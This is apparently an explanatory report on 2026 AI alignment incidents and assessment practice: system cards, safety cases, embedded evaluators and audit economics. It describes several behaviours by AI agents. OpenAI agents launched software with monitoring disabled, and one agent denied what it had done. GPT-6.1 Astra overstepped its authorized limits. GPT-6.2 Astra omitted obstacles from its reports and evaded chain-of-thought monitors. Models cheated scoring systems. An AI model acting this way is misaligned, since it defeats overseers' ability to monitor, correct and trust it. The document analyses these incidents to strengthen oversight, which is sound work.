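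"Collusion" is a poor description of either case, and "evading oversight" is a better one. The agents were working through ordinary delegation, in which one gave an order or garbled a requirement and the other complied. A single agent could have done the same thing alone. A broad reading of the definition would still include both cases, because two agents produced a result that nobody had approved. Astra's false denial is more troubling than its use of a helper.

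OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent created a gap in monitoring coverage by launching new software with monitoring turned off. The agent was still monitored, but the software was not. The monitoring method also seems to have failed. OpenAI already required auto-review for all internal use of its coding tool and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, but neither run stopped automatically, and neither case received the severity rating that immediately pages the security team.

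This counts somewhat against OpenAI's confidence that auto-review would have flagged the July attack. But the reviewer could miss an edit to a list of alert recipients and still catch a break-in to another company's servers, which is easier to recognize. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring, and plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each type of work.

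### What would explain the October cases

OpenAI wrote that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." It doesn't know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters, which would be closer to a mistake, or have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular", which would be closer to a hidden goal. Both explanations are consistent with an agent that convinces itself of a convenient reading of its instructions.

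OpenAI plans to investigate using paired evaluations, resampling and probes of the models' activations, according to Help Net Security. A paired evaluation could, for example, give an agent the same job in two versions, one with a safety monitor in the way and one with an equally inconvenient component unrelated to safety. If the agent removed both equally often, it would probably just be clearing obstacles. If it removed the monitor much more often, that would suggest the behavior was specific to oversight.

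Resampling means returning to the moment before the agent's decision and running the agent from there many times. If it disabled the alerts in 60 of 100 continuations, the behaviour would be a stable tendency in that situation. If it did so in only one, the original run would be a rare event, but one that still matters to a company running agents on this scale.

The probes will be harder to interpret. As the collusion benchmarks showed, a probe trained on agents that researchers have told to misbehave may mostly detect the instruction. No one had told these agents to disable anything. Resampling could supply better training examples, because runs where the agent keeps the monitor and runs where it disables it would start from identical text. The probe would then have to read the agent's activations while the agent was reasoning toward the decision.

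## How developers and outside auditors now assess a model's alignment

AI companies have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use and sell, even when they can't fully explain how their existing models behave. They publish their reasons in a system card, a report released with the model. As of November 2026, the newest cards covered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

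### The argument behind a "low" rating

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's assessments use automated behavioural audits, like the one Bowman reviewed, and inspect and change the model's activations.

Monitoring continues while Anthropic's staff use a model. Some monitors read records afterward, including records from training and tests. Other safeguards can stop an action before it does harm. These include sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach, classifiers that block some actions, and reviews of proposed code changes.

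The card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) for the argument that connects this evidence to the rating. The report, which predates Opus 5.5, distinguishes between kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |
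| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment, so the rating depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim. It says that its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment assessment each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and that its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and the way it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". No single reason supports "very unlikely", so the strength of the combined case depends on how independent the four reasons are.

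Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each reason to think it is aligned is evidence that would be three times as likely if it were. Four independent reasons would lower the chance of misalignment to 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. If all four reasons repeated the same evidence, the chance would fall only to 25%. Evaluation awareness could make the reasons overlap, because both the earlier models and the new one would look safe if they behaved well only in tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models are better at acting covertly than it believes. It also published a review of the risk assessment by Claude, but a review by Anthropic's own model is not an independent check.

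Anthropic's alignment risk ratings have risen slightly. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the risk from another model, Fable 5, as "very low". Anthropic later rated the risk from both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 as "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with the Mythos 5.2 rating, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without saying in advance what result would change its mind.

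None of the main claims in Anthropic's argument is specifically about groups of agents. A pervasive goal would presumably affect every copy of a model, so the argument covers part of the danger. But the July collusion at OpenAI also depended on impossible tasks and a shared software store, which an audit of one agent at a time wouldn't reproduce. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, later said the field lacks "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" in such groups, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

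### The release that OpenAI shelved

In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. But according to the news site Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's control over its written chain of thought (CoT) "reduces the trustworthiness of CoT for detecting model alignment".

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

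This is good evidence that an assessment can change a decision, because giving up a flagship model's release is expensive. It is weaker evidence that the tests would catch a hidden goal, because GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits where OpenAI could see it. A model that overstepped them only outside tests might have passed. Shelving a public release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, and the incidents of July and October both happened inside OpenAI.

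In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Thezvi concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects test scores to become more misleading as models improve. The card's findings support that expectation, because a similar score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognizes more of the tests.

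### What a safety case has to argue

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The developer has to explain why good test results mean harm is unlikely in actual use, not just list the results.

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that a model couldn't scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), points out that a model may not need to work out its situation if leaked credentials or overly broad access give it what it needs. Tests confined to one session also miss awareness that builds up over several. The reviewers found that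 oversight was "assumed, not evidenced" at one step. They also recommended setting the threshold for dangerous stealth below the level of the best humans, since an agent may act too fast for people to follow and have more opportunities to do harm.

OpenAI applies the idea to training and internal use as well as to release. Apollo Research, which will examine OpenAI's models from the inside, plans to assess four claims that together make up much of such a case. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

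- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Even demanding tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) fail to produce it.
- No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned its way toward it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Subversion here means undermining the alignment or control of a model or its successors. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a record with no detected attempts means little if the monitors can't detect subversion. The first claim is also hard to defend, because earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for during reinforcement learning.

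OpenAI also plans to automatically terminate any internal workload that lacks an adequate safety case for its monitoring, according to Help Net Security. The incidents of 2026 suggest that such a case would have to show three things: the monitor covers every agent, including software that agents launch themselves; it detects misbehaviour by agents that are trying to avoid it; and someone acts on the alarm in time. Even if monitoring covered 95% of workloads and detected 90% of serious misbehaviour in those, and staff responded properly to 90% of the alarms, OpenAI would stop only about 77% of cases.

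### Bringing evaluators inside

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised the same. On September 29, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or who they would report to.

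Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025, and they run a business group together. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that does could lose much more than the evaluation contract if it publishes unfavorable findings.

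Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this kind of arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their loan packages and could take a package to a more compliant agency if they didn't like the rating. Scholl was criticizing a proposal for government-licensed AI auditors, but the same problem arises whenever a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, though they would still need Anthropic's permission to enter.

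OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones, and the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
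|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
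| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

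Access to staff matters because some failures leave little trace in a model. An assessor who saw only the model and its test results could easily miss a mistake like the staff's response to the June warning at OpenAI.

Staff may also be reluctant to talk. Before it announced the assessors, OpenAI fired three employees, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first and second on the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. Both believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

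Apollo won some useful rights. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then tell which questions Apollo answered and which it couldn't investigate.

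*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a set of levels for grading outside audits. At one level, auditors examine samples and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they can miss long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs. At the highest level, several auditors work with a company for years and would quickly discover if a key safety assumption stopped being true. A six-week pilot review of company-approved materials is much closer to the sampling level.

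Government investigators may get further, because they don't depend on the company's goodwill. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI labs, and California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### When random audits deter violations

Even an auditor with full access can't check everything agents do. In an October 2026 working paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model a company that inspects an AI agent's actions at random. The agent can follow the rules, or break them and spend effort hiding the evidence. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* lists three conditions under which infrequent audits deter every type of agent in the model. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not know beforehand which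 actions the company will audit, and the penalty built into the agent's objective must be large enough.

A simplified calculation shows why the evidence matters so much. If a violation gains the agent g, the company audits a share a of actions, evidence survives with probability s, and the penalty is L, breaking the rules doesn't pay when

a × s × L > g

With g = 1 and audits of 5% of actions, a penalty above 20 is enough to deter the agent if the evidence always survives. If concealment cuts the chance of survival to 10%, the penalty has to exceed 200. If the agent can erase all the evidence, no penalty is large enough. This matches what Motwani and colleagues concluded about penalties for secret collusion.

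In the model, more frequent audits deter some agents from breaking the rules but give those that still break them more reason to hide it. The share of violations that auditors detect can therefore fall even when there are fewer violations, so the detection rate is a poor measure of success.

Gans and Holden also consider impossible tasks. An agent that gets credit only for finishing has little to lose by cheating, since it already expects to fail. Giving it credit for recognizing that a task is impossible and stopping would give it a reason not to cheat. OpenAI's agents in July faced much the same incentives, because the unsolved tasks dominated their message board. But Gans and Holden's model is theoretical, and it assumes that agents weigh gains against penalties, which real AI models may not do consistently. It also describes a company auditing its own agents, and when outsiders audit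 a company, the company controls most of the records.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

Outsiders can test a released model without anyone's permission. The startup Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often models cheat a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions. The large differences make it unlikely that all the models recognized the tests and behaved well, but recognition could still explain part of a low score. The tests also measure visible cheating rather than hidden goals.

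| Developer's claim | What outsiders can do | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| A released model rarely cheats | Run their own tests | How it behaves in internal use |
| Monitors can catch misbehaviour from the model's reasoning | Run the tests OpenAI has released, where they can see the reasoning | Results that depend on hidden reasoning or internal monitors |
| Activations show no worrying signs | Repeat the analysis only if they have the weights | Nearly everything, for closed models |
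| No model attempted subversion in internal use | Assessors can examine the records they receive | Whether those records are complete |
| Misalignment risk is "low" | Criticize the argument | Much of the evidence, and how to weigh it |

Outside testing of one claim can also make another look better supported than it is. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 cites external tests whose results support its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. METR's assessment of Opus 5.5 covered that ability but explicitly did not cover alignment. METR took no payment and approved the final text of its summary after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it.

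When outsiders get enough access, they can produce an estimate that casts doubt on the developer's conclusion. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic uses a sustained doubling as the mark in its assessments, and it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold. thezvi argues that nobody can be confident in that conclusion given METR's estimate, although the estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability. Nobody can yet compare the "low" rating for misalignment with an outside estimate in the same way.
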